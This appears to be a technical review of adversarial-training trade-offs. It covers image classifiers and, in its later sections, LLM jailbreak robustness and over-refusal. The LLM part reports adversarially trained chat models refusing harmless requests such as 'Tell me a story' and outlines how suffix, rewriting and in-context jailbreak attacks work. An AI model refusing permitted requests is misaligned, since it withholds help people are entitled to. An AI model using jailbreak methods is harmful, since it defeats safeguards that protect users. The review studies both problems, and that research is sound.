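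Zhong extends the negative results to bounds for particular model classes. For typical linear models and neural networks, the worst-case value of a convex loss or of the ordinary sigmoid loss gives no useful bound on excess robust error.

### More than two classes

With two classes, the point in the ball with the highest logistic loss is also the one most likely to be misclassified. This can fail with three. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 40% and the others 30% each at one point, but gives the true class 45% and the others 50% and 5% at another. Cross-entropy is higher at the first point (0.92 compared with 0.80), but only the second is misclassified. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first point and miss the error.

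*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that using the same surrogate loss for the attack and the defence is a fundamental flaw of adversarial training. It argues that the two must optimise different objectives for training to keep its guarantees about classification error.

### Weighted sums

Frank and Niles-Weed's characterisation and the later uniqueness theorem and bounds cover only the robust loss, but the counterexample extends to weighted sums of the standard and robust losses. With scores of 1/n at the centre and −1/n elsewhere, the standard loss also approaches its minimum of φ(0) as n grows, so any mixture of the two losses does too. The same mixture of 0/1 losses is (1 + α)/2 for these scores and 1/2 for a constant classifier. So no convex loss is consistent for the mixture at any α above 0, although the excess error shrinks as α decreases.

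The same scores are also a counterexample for the common version of TRADES that uses the KL divergence. As the scores shrink, the standard loss approaches its minimum and the divergence approaches 0, yet the adversary can change every prediction. The bound of Zhang and colleagues does not cover this version because it uses a different penalty, φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ), which approaches φ(0) rather than 0.

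The ρ-margin loss remains consistent for mixtures, meaning weighted averages of the natural and robust losses. It is never smaller than the 0/1 loss, and equals it when every score is ρ or −ρ. Both facts also hold for these mixtures, so the surrogate and 0/1 mixtures have the same minimum, and the 0/1 mixture's excess over that minimum is never larger than the surrogate's. This argument works only for boundary weights β up to 1, because a larger β makes the weight on natural error negative.

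Mao and colleagues come closest to a guarantee for a weighted sum that people use in training. Their loss adds a smoothing term to a standard loss such as cross-entropy, and they prove a bound for it that accounts for the model class. But the bound covers only robust error, so users cannot work out from it which weight gives a desired balance between natural and robust error.

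## Can one fixed weight reach the best trade-offs?

Most users choose the weight between a standard and a robust loss by trial and error. They train a network at each of several weights and keep the network whose natural and robust errors suit them best. This finds the best trade-offs only if each of them minimises the weighted sum of the two losses at some weight. The best trade-offs form the Pareto frontier. A classifier is on the frontier if no other classifier has a lower error of one kind without a higher error of the other.

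### What a weighted sum can select

If both errors have a positive weight, every minimiser of (1 − α)N + αR lies on the frontier. If a minimiser were off the frontier, another classifier would have a lower N or R without a higher value of the other, and therefore a lower weighted sum.

This guarantee fails at α = 1, where natural error has no separate weight, so a minimiser can make unnecessary natural mistakes, as in Frank's rare-class example. It also fails when the boundary weight β is above 1, because natural error then has a negative weight in the equivalent sum of N and R.

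The converse of the guarantee is false, because some classifiers on the frontier do not minimise the sum for any weight. Suppose there are only three classifiers to choose from.

| Classifier | N | R | Weighted sum at α = 0.30 | at α = 0.43 | at α = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 21.5 | 28.6 | 38.0 |
| B | 14% | 52% | 25.4 | 30.3 | 36.8 |
| C | 20% | 40% | 26.0 | 28.6 | 32.0 |

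B is on the frontier because it is more robust than A and more accurate than C. But no fixed α gives B the lowest sum: A has the lowest when α is below 3/7 (about 0.43), C has the lowest when α is above 3/7, and the two tie at 3/7. On a graph of R against N, B lies above the straight line from A to C, so the frontier bends inward at B.

If B's robust error were 48%, B would lie on the line through A and C. All three would tie at α = 3/7, and no weight would make B the only minimiser. At 44%, the frontier would bend outward and B would have the lowest weighted sum for every α between 0.36 and 0.60. The striped distribution's frontier is a straight line, so its minimiser jumps at β = 1/2.

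Users who accept a random choice between classifiers lose little from an inward bend. Suppose they use A on each input with probability 0.4 and C otherwise. The natural error is then 14%, the same as B's. The robust error is at most 48%, because the adversary must choose one perturbation before knowing which classifier will answer. This is lower than B's robust error, but the advantage doesn't hold if the adversary can resubmit an input until it gets a wrong answer.

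### Linear regression, where weights are enough

In linear regression, the standard and robust losses are both convex in the model's parameters. If we average the parameters of two models, each loss of the new model is at most the average of that loss for the original two. The frontier of best trade-offs therefore has no inward bends, and Javanmard and colleagues trace all of it by minimising a weighted sum of the two losses at different weights.

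In their setting, the features are independent and normally distributed, and the target is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The adversary may move an input by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. They prove that every point on the frontier is a shrunken copy of the true weights. Let s be the factor by which the model multiplies them. If the noise and the true weights both have size 1 in suitable units, the two risks (average squared errors) are

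standard risk = e² = 1 + (1 − s)²

adversarial risk = e² + ε²s² + 2√(2/π) · ε · s · e

The adversary adds εs to the size of every error, so its influence grows with the size of the weights. The table gives values from these formulas for ε = 0.5, the radius Javanmard and colleagues use when they plot the frontier.

| Mixing weight α | Factor s | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
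| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Increasing α from zero at first improves robustness with little increase in standard risk. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 lowers the adversarial risk by 0.13 and raises the standard risk by 0.01. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers the adversarial risk by only 0.05 and raises the standard risk by 0.16.

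A model that always predicts 0, the counterpart of a constant classifier, has a risk of 2 on both measures. According to the formulas, it minimises the robust loss alone once ε reaches about 0.89, and it minimises the mixture once α × ε reaches that value. Giving the standard loss equal weight therefore doubles the radius at which this model becomes optimal, to about 1.77.

Javanmard and colleagues also prove that, in this setting with unlimited data, training on the robust loss alone can reach every point on the frontier by varying the training radius instead of the loss weight. This works because a smaller radius also shrinks the model's weights less. For example, training at a radius of about 0.29 gives the same model as weighting the two losses equally at a radius of 0.5.

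With limited data, the models fall short of the frontier but approach it as the number of examples per parameter grows. When there are fewer examples than parameters, adversarial training at small and moderate radii also lowers the standard risk, so there is no trade-off at those radii. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) links adversarial training to established methods that shrink a model's weights, and notes that the training problem is convex but still slow to solve.

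### Conflicting gradients

A deep network's losses are not convex in its parameters, so the frontier may bend inward, and training may also stop far from it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, blame the second problem on conflict between two gradients, that of the standard loss, g_c, and that of the robust loss, g_a. They measure the conflict by

μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

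which is large when both gradients are long and point in different directions. They prove that μ grows at most in proportion to ε² for perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. This is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that conflict grows with ε.

To test the idea, they trained a linear model to distinguish 1s from 2s in MNIST, with equal weights on the two losses and perturbation radii ε from 0.05 to 0.3. For a linear model, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so weak attacks could not distort the result. As ε rose, μ grew almost quadratically, and both natural and robust accuracy fell.

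However, gradient conflict cannot stop this model from reaching the frontier of its two training losses. Both losses are convex, so the minimum of their weighted sum lies on that frontier. At the minimum, the weighted gradients sum to zero, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. Strong conflict should therefore be expected on the frontier, and the falling accuracies may only reflect a harder task. In a deep network, the gradients can also cancel at a poor solution, and μ alone does not distinguish the two cases.

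Xue and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a rule that depends on the angle between the gradients. The user sets a target cosine γ. If the cosine between g_a and g_c is above γ, the update is g_c alone. Otherwise, the update is g_a plus just enough of g_c to make the cosine between the update and g_c equal to γ. The table shows the result for γ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length.

| Cosine between gradients | Multiple of g_c added to g_a | Equivalent α | Robust loss after a small step |
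|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | only g_c | 0 | falls |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.68 | falls |
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.43 | falls |
| −0.6 | 1.67 | 0.38 | unchanged |
| −0.8 | 1.60 | 0.38 | rises |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | no step |

The rule puts natural accuracy first. Every step lowers the standard loss, but raises the robust loss if the gradients conflict strongly. Xue and colleagues point out that a mixture gets stuck when the gradients are equal and opposite, and claim that their rule avoids this. But their formula also gives an update of zero in that case, as the last row shows.

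They report that the rule gives better natural and robust accuracy than fixed-weight training across several datasets, networks and attacks, without extra computation. Their measurements of conflict on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 compare the rule with only two fixed weights, 0.5 and 1, which are too few to show that no fixed weight would do as well.

### A limit on the standard loss

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, have two objections to a fixed weight. The right value depends on the task, so a weight that works on one dataset is little guide to another. And the usual theory guarantees only that the weighted total carries over to new data, not that each loss does. They propose to minimise the average worst-case loss subject to

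average standard loss ≤ ρ

The user chooses ρ, which is easier to interpret than a weight. With ten equally common classes, a constant classifier has a loss of at least 2.30, so any ρ below that excludes constant classifiers at every radius. But if ρ is too low for any network to reach, the problem has no solution.

A standard way to solve such a problem is to learn the weight ν during training. The algorithm alternates between updating the network to lower the robust loss plus ν times the standard loss, and adjusting ν. It raises ν if the standard loss is above ρ and lowers it, though never below 0, if the loss is below ρ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's later thesis, describes the team's algorithm as "primal-dual style", the name for methods that learn the solution and the multiplier (here ν) together.

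In principle, a limit on natural error can select classifiers that no fixed weight can. If natural error may be at most 15%, B is the best of the three classifiers in the example above, because C breaks the limit and A is less robust. Training with a learned weight ν still has trouble finding B. When ν is below 4/3, C minimises the sum but breaks the limit, so ν rises. When ν is above 4/3, A minimises the sum and is well within the limit, so ν falls. As a result, training swings between A and C. Robey and colleagues use duality results for non-convex problems to justify solving the constrained problem with multipliers.

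They report a ResNet-18 with more than 85% natural and more than 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But they also changed the attack. Their algorithm samples perturbations at random and favours those with a high loss, rather than searching for one worst point, and PGD is a limiting case of it. The accuracies therefore don't show how much the limit on the standard loss contributed.

### One network for many settings

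A user who wants to change the trade-off later would normally have to train again. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by giving the network the weight as an extra input. During training, the weight is drawn at random, and small added layers use it to rescale the network's internal signals. The user can then change the weight at any time without retraining. However, training still aims to minimize a weighted sum for each weight, so it cannot reach points where the trade-off curve bends inward.

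*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) uses the perturbation radius ε as the extra input. A small network converts ε into two numbers for each channel of the main network, one that rescales the channel's signal and one that shifts it. For a ResNet-18, this adds 4.6% to the parameter count and less than 0.1% to the computation per image.

They trained at radii of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels and compared the result with five networks, each trained by PGD at one radius. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under a 20-step PGD attack.

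| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, trained at 0 | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Separate, trained at 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% |
| Separate, trained at 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| Conditional, input 0 | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| Conditional, input 1/255 | 92.9% | 22.2% |
| Conditional, input 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

Hou and Liu's headline results are 93.9% natural accuracy at input 0 and 45.2% robust accuracy at input 8/255. No single setting achieves both, so a user would have to know whether an image was under attack before choosing the input. Hou and Liu leave unknown radii to future work. A fair comparison uses the same setting for both accuracies. At input 8/255, the conditional network is still about three points more accurate than the separate network on clean images, and two points more accurate under PGD.

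AutoAttack reverses the second of these gains. At 8/255, it lowers the conditional network's accuracy to 25.3%, compared with 31.3% for the separate network. With a larger network, the figures are 24.5% and 37.5%. The paper states that the conditional network matches or beats the separate ones under all attacks, but its tables contradict this at the largest radius.

Hou and Liu also varied how often training used clean images. For an ordinary network, drawing clean images with probability p is equivalent on average to giving the standard loss a weight of p. Each cell below gives natural accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at 8/255, each measured with the matching input.

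| Share of clean images | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide network | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.1 / 43.5 | 94.2 / 48.3 | 64.5 / 18.0 | 73.3 / 21.8 |
| 33% | 92.8 / 44.9 | 94.6 / 46.6 | 66.2 / 17.6 | 74.9 / 21.5 |
| 43% | 93.9 / 45.2 | 94.4 / 45.4 | 68.0 / 18.2 | 75.4 / 22.2 |
| 50% | 93.6 / 44.2 | 94.9 / 43.7 | 68.7 / 18.0 | 76.5 / 21.1 |

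More clean images usually raised natural accuracy, by up to four points, but had no consistent effect on robust accuracy. Only the wide network on CIFAR-10 showed the usual trade-off, with robust accuracy falling steadily by 4.6 points. A conditional network should depend less on the share of clean images than an ordinary one, because it can give different answers at different radii. If it were perfectly flexible, it could minimise the loss at each radius separately, and the share would not matter.

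### Combining an accurate and a robust model

One can also train an accurate network and a robust network separately and average their predictions. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) do this in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. If the robust network has a weight of w, the combined probability of each class is

(1 − w) × accurate network's probability + w × robust network's probability

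Suppose that, throughout the ball, the robust network gives the true class a probability at least m higher than any other class. At worst, the adversary makes the accurate network give a wrong class a probability of 1. The combined answer is still right if w × m is greater than 1 − w, where w is the robust network's weight. At w = 0.8, a lead of more than 25 percentage points is enough. At w = 0.5, the lead would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

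The accurate network helps where the robust one has low confidence. Suppose that for a clean picture of a cat, the robust network assigns 40% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", while the accurate network assigns 99% to "cat". At w = 0.8, the combined probabilities are about 52% for "cat" and 40% for "dog". So averaging works well if the robust network has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong.

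Bai and colleagues add a third network that chooses w for each input. On CIFAR-100, they report 85.2% natural accuracy and 38.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. However, every prediction requires running several networks, and an adversary can attack the one that chooses w.

Two models can instead teach a single student, which avoids the extra computation at the time of use. *MMT-ARD* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The student learns to imitate an ordinary CLIP model on clean images and an adversarially trained one on perturbed images. The table orders the ImageNet results by the robust teacher's share of the weight. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a PGD attack with a radius of 2 brightness levels.

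| Weight on robust teacher | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 72.1% | 11.5% |
| 0.67 | 71.3% | 16.2% |
| 0.75 | 69.9% | 18.8% |
| 0.80 | 68.7% | 21.8% |
| 0.86 | 63.9% | 34.4% |
| 0.88 | 63.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.96 | 62.9% | 34.6% |
| 1.00 | 62.0% | 34.6% |

Up to a weight of 0.86, the results lie close to a straight line, with robust accuracy rising about 2.8 points for each point of natural accuracy lost. The theory predicts that a small change in weight can have a large effect where the curve is nearly straight, and more than half of the gain in robustness comes between 0.80 and 0.86. Beyond 0.86, the curve bends sharply, and more weight on the robust teacher lowers natural accuracy for almost no gain in robustness.

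Li and colleagues also vary the weight from image to image, giving the robust teacher more weight when it is confident relative to the clean teacher. This produced 63.5% natural and 34.8% robust accuracy, compared with 63.9% and 34.4% for a fixed weight of 0.86, so the main benefit of the adaptive weight was avoiding the search for a good fixed one. The abstract reports a gain of 4.32 points in robust accuracy over a single teacher, but the main results table shows a gain of 0.34 points, from 49.00% to 49.34% at a radius of 1 brightness level.

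### Weights in certified training

All these methods train on attacks, which may miss the worst perturbation. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low enough value proves that no perturbation within ε succeeds. The simplest bound comes from interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with the interval of values the adversary may choose, then computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer. If a layer has weights W and biases b, and its input intervals have centres c and half-widths r, then its output intervals before any non-linear step have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

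The bound is loose because it treats units as if they varied independently. Suppose two units both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors accumulate across layers. Training can reduce them by shrinking the weights, including those the network needs for accurate predictions.

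The bound can be exact for a constant classifier, because the classifier's weights can all be zero, so a bound that is loose for other networks favours constant classifiers. Suppose a network for ten classes has a standard loss of 0.5 and a true worst-case loss of 1.5, but the bound on its worst-case loss is 4. The network's combined loss is lower than the constant classifier's 2.30 at every α if the true worst-case loss is used, but higher once α exceeds 0.51 if the bound is used. At α = 0.5, the network's combined loss with the bound is 2.25, only slightly below the constant classifier's.

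This makes the standard loss much more important than in PGD training. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) start with the standard loss alone. They then gradually shift weight to the bound, typically until the two are equal, while raising ε from 0 to its target. This schedule lets the network learn useful features before the bound can push it towards a constant classifier.

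De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, use a weight for a different purpose. One of their losses is

(1 − a) × loss under attack + a × interval bound

The true worst-case loss lies between the loss under attack and the upper bound, so some value of a gives it exactly. If the attack reaches 1.4 in the example above, that value of a is about 0.04. Pure interval training, at a = 1, greatly overestimates this network's worst-case loss, and a constant classifier has a lower loss than the network once a exceeds 0.35. However, De Palma and colleagues found that the closest approximation to the worst-case loss does not always give the best trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness, so the user still has to tune a by experiment.

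### Comparisons on equal terms

None of these deep-network experiments traces the true frontier, so each method's reported advantage depends on how well its authors trained the alternatives. *Robust Alignment* has one of the more careful comparisons. Its method uses milder perturbations near the decision boundary (a tenth of ε in these experiments) and adds a consistency term. To compute this term, the method perturbs two altered copies of an image, such as different crops, and averages them. The term penalizes differences between the model's prediction for this average and the average of its predictions for the unperturbed copies.

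The researchers trained four rival methods themselves, with the same optimiser, the same number of epochs and 10-step attacks. The table gives results for three of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Each cell shows natural accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. Cons-AT makes two altered copies of each image, perturbs both, and penalises the model if its predictions for them differ.

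| Method | ResNet-18 | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.9 / 46.7 | 87.5 / 51.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 79.7 / 47.6 | 85.4 / 51.9 |
| Cons-AT | 83.4 / 47.7 | 86.9 / 50.8 |
| Robust Alignment | 83.7 / 47.9 | 87.5 / 51.8 |

On the ResNet-18, Robust Alignment improves on PGD training by about a point on both measures, but it is only 0.2 to 0.3 points ahead of Cons-AT, which is about as much as results vary between runs. The method still needs a weight for its consistency term, and this works best between 1 and 3. It also attacks several versions of each image, so training methods for the same number of epochs does not equalize their computation. The paper copies the accuracies of most of the other methods from earlier publications, where the training differed.

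The remaining comparisons are less even. Li and colleagues tested all their weights with the same PGD attack, but not with AutoAttack. Hou and Liu used the same attacks throughout, but they trained one network in place of five, so the separate networks used more computation in total.

How well the baseline is trained can matter more than the method. At 8/255, Hou and Liu's PGD-trained ResNet-18 has 31.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one in *Robust Alignment* has 46.7%. *Robust Alignment* penalised large weights 25 times as strongly and kept the most robust version of the network from each run. This 15-point gap is many times the gain that *Robust Alignment* reports over PGD training.

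## Language models that refuse every request

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some users get round this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to draw out harmful answers. Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. A model that replies "Sorry, I can't do that" to every message has an attack success rate of 0 against any jailbreak, but it is useless. If the training loss covers only harmful prompts, such a model can minimise the loss.

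### One reply that minimises the loss

*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a standard set of harmful requests for testing models, also describes an early method of adversarial training called R2D2. Each training example has a harmful prompt, a reply t that complies with it and a fixed refusal r. An automated attack alters the prompt to make t more likely. Training then lowers

−log(1 − f(t|x)) − log f(r|x)

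where f(t|x) is the probability that the model answers the altered prompt x with t. The first term is the "away" loss, which makes the harmful reply less likely, and the second is the "toward" loss, which makes the refusal more likely.

If the model gives the refusal r with probability 1 for every prompt, then t has probability 0 and both terms are 0. Since neither term can be negative, refusing everything minimises the loss, however strong the attack.

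On images, a constant classifier minimises robust error only if the classes lie close enough together. When a language model is trained on an adversarial loss alone, every prompt is harmful and refusal is always the right reply. The data in effect contain a single class, so a model that always refuses makes no mistakes at any perturbation size.

### Where the comparison with a constant classifier fails

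A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a chat model produces text, so a fixed refusal is only one of many useless ways for it to reach an attack success rate of 0. It can also refuse in different words, change the subject or write gibberish.

Harmless prompts serve as the standard data, but they are not the unperturbed versions of the attacked prompts. Natural and robust error are measured on the same inputs, so robust error equals natural error plus boundary error. No such equation connects the attack success rate with the share of harmless requests refused, because these are measured on different prompts.

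Adversarial training also has a different aim for chat models than for classifiers. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that a robust classifier must keep its label when the input changes, whereas a safe chat model must avoid harmful text whatever the prompt. If an attack changes a harmful prompt so much that it becomes harmless, a helpful answer is not a failure. In principle, a chat model can therefore answer every harmless request and resist every attack, even if the perturbation is unlimited. By contrast, if perturbations to images were unlimited, the best robust classifier would be a constant one.

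The exception is a request that some people make for good reasons and others for bad ones. *HarmBench* tries to exclude such requests from its test set, and gives the example of encryption code, which both security developers and ransomware writers need.

### Adding a utility loss

R2D2 excludes the fixed refusal with a third term, the standard loss on a dataset of ordinary conversations. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, kept all three terms but made the attack much cheaper. Instead of searching for altered text, they used projected gradient descent to move the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words inside the model. Their method, CAT, minimises the average of

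0.5 × [−log f(r|x + δ)] + 0.5 × log f(t|x + δ) + 1 × [−log f(y|u)]

where δ is the perturbation, u a harmless prompt and y a good reply to it. The last term is the utility loss. They used seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

The away term here is log f(t|x + δ), which falls without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and models with an extreme away loss stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore limited how far training could push the toward and away terms. They also report that the *HarmBench* team had found the utility loss necessary to stop the model from refusing every prompt. The two-part objective was still in use when *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) described it as an adversarial loss plus a utility loss.

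Any positive weight on the utility loss rules out a model that can only refuse, because such a model gives the good reply y a probability of 0, which makes its utility loss infinite. But the utility loss can stay low for a model that is merely more likely to refuse than to reply, even if it refuses many requests in practice. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request with probability 55% and otherwise replies as it did before training. If it always outputs its most likely next word, as many evaluations require, it refuses every time. Yet its utility loss rises by only −log 0.45, or 0.80, for the whole reply, which is 0.004 per word if the reply is 200 words long.

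### Refusals despite the utility loss

Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", and checked the replies by hand. The table compares these results with success rates for two attacks on 40 harmful requests. One attack adds a computed string to the prompt, and the other uses a second language model to rewrite it. CAPO is a variant without a utility loss.

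| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered | Added string succeeds | Rewriting succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | original | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| | R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Phi-3-Mini | original | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| | CAT | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| | CAPO, no utility loss | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B | original | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO, no utility loss | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

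The R2D2 model was trained with a utility loss throughout and still refused more than half of 40 harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to grammar. The harmful training prompts are mostly commands that begin with words like "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the harmless requests have the same form. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely.

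The model had thus learned to refuse a style of prompt. Refusing everything is a trivial solution, and the utility loss rules it out only in regions of the input space that have harmless examples. In a region with only harmful examples, such as the commands here, constant refusal still minimises the loss.

Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because they often omit the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, while the original Zephyr model refused none.

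### Training without harmless examples

CAPO tests whether the utility loss is necessary. For each harmful prompt, it computes

m = log[f(r|x + δ) / f₀(r|x)] − log[f(t|x + δ) / f₀(t|x)]

where f₀ is the model before adversarial training. The quantity m measures how much training has shifted the odds from the harmful reply towards the refusal. With the settings that Xhonneux and colleagues list, the loss is (m − 2)². It is lowest when the odds of refusal, under attack, are about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. Beyond that point, the loss rises again, so training has no reason to make refusals ever more likely.

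On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO answered more harmless requests than CAT and was more robust to both attacks in the table. A third attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, succeeded on 17.5% of requests against CAPO and none against CAT. On Gemma-2B, the two methods answered the same share of harmless requests. A utility loss is therefore not always necessary in practice.

The CAPO loss uses only harmful prompts and their perturbed versions, so a model that behaves like the trained one on those inputs and refuses everything else has exactly the same loss. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the comparison with f₀ keeps the model from collapsing into refusal, but the loss alone does not rule this out. CAPO avoids this solution because training starts from a helpful model and stops increasing m once it reaches 2. Like the schedules that keep image classifiers from collapsing, it changes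 which of the models with equally low loss training reaches.

### Staying close to the original model

A developer who starts with a helpful model can also penalise changes in its behaviour on harmless prompts. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked the model's internal signals at several layers and tried two ways of preserving its usefulness. They either alternated adversarial training with ordinary training on harmless conversations or penalised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's. The KL penalty generally worked better.

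The circuit breakers of Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, apply the same principle to internal representations, the vectors that a network computes from its input. Let z₀ be the original model's representation of a text and z the new model's. Training minimises

c₁ × max(0, cos(z, z₀)) on harmful text + c₂ × ‖z − z₀‖₂ on harmless text

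The first term, the rerouting loss, falls to 0 when the new representation of a harmful text is at right angles to the old one. The model then tends to produce nonsense instead of harmful instructions. Without the second term, the retain loss, a model could minimise the objective by scrambling its representation of every text, a different trivial solution from refusing everything.

The weights change during training. For Llama 3, a chat model from Meta, training takes 150 steps and the weights at step s are

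c₁ = 10 × (1 − s/300) and c₂ = 10 × s/300

In circuit-breaker training, the weights on the rerouting and retain losses are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 each at the end. Training starts with a copy of the original model, for which the retain loss is already 0. Gowal and colleagues' certified training instead shifts weight from the standard loss to the robust loss, because it starts with an untrained network.

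Zou and colleagues also tested removing the examples of correct refusals that they normally include in the retain data for Llama 3. This lowered the average attack success rate from 2.5% to 0.6%, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of conversational ability. Some of the robustness gained by weakening the retain loss thus comes from damaging the model.

On 500 ordinary user requests, circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for the Mistral model. The R2D2 model refused 10.6%. Zou and colleagues also counted garbled replies as refusals, which matters because circuit breakers can turn an answer into nonsense. The average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral.

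### Measuring excessive refusal

Ordinary requests are an easy test because few resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) collects safe requests that look unsafe. It attributes refusals of such requests to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. *OR-Bench* (2024) generates similar prompts automatically on a larger scale. It defines over-refusal as declining to give a helpful answer when a safe and plausible one is possible. In one example, a shopkeeper asks about popular shoplifting methods to look out for them.

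Scoring methods vary too. Sheshadri and colleagues searched replies for stock refusal phrases, while *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) used another language model, GPT-5.1, to judge whether a refusal was unwarranted.

How often a model appears to refuse harmless requests can depend on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and their adversarially trained Llama 3 models answered 99.8% of them. When Hu and colleagues gave *XSTest* prompts to the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri's team had released, it complied with only 44.4%. The original Llama 3 complied with 66.0% of the *XSTest* prompts, so much of the gap between the two tests comes from the prompts and the scoring. But the drop in compliance from adversarial training is visible only on *XSTest*, the harder test.

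Some developers, including Zou and colleagues, put *XSTest* prompts in the training data. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this critical for discouraging trivial strategies, such as refusing every input that contains certain words. This is sensible, but *XSTest* is then no longer a fair test of the resulting model.

### Robustness and refusal in the same models

Hu and colleagues compared several methods on both measures in 2026. Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), aims to cover more of the ways people might phrase a harmful request. A diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, starts from a harmful reply and generates prompts that could have led to it. Training then perturbs the embeddings of these prompts, as CAT does. The loss combines the away and toward terms with a KL penalty on harmless conversations,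 which Hu and colleagues include to prevent degenerate solutions. The three weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 for Llama 3, and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.25 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of five types of attack produces a harmful answer.

| Model | Training | Attack success | *XSTest* compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | original | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
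| | CAT | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| | Latent adversarial training | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| | Circuit breakers | 94% | 67.2% (trained on *XSTest*) | 63.6% |
| | DAT | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | original | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| | CAT | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| | DAT | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

The methods reported as robust in 2024 were not robust to these attacks. Circuit breakers, for example, failed on 94 of 100 harmful requests. Every method except circuit breakers also lowered *XSTest* compliance by about 20 points or more, while MMLU scores hardly changed. A developer who checked only MMLU would conclude that adversarial training had almost no side effects.

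On Llama 3, DAT and CAT have the same compliance, but DAT's attack success rate is 52 points lower. A model can therefore become more robust without refusing more harmless requests. On Qwen2.5, DAT is again far more robust, but its compliance is eight points lower than CAT's. Hu and colleagues also varied the weight on the KL penalty and the number of attack steps for Llama 3. DAT gave the better trade-off at every setting they tried, and when they tuned it to comply almost as often as the original model, it was still about as robust as earlier adversarial training.

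The choice of harmless examples matters, as well as their weight. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that training with a general collection of harmless instructions still left strong over-refusal. Its method extracts the phrases that trigger refusals from harmful training prompts and uses them to write harmless prompts. This gave a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with far fewer harmless examples, as we would expect if models refuse whatever the harmless examples don't cover.

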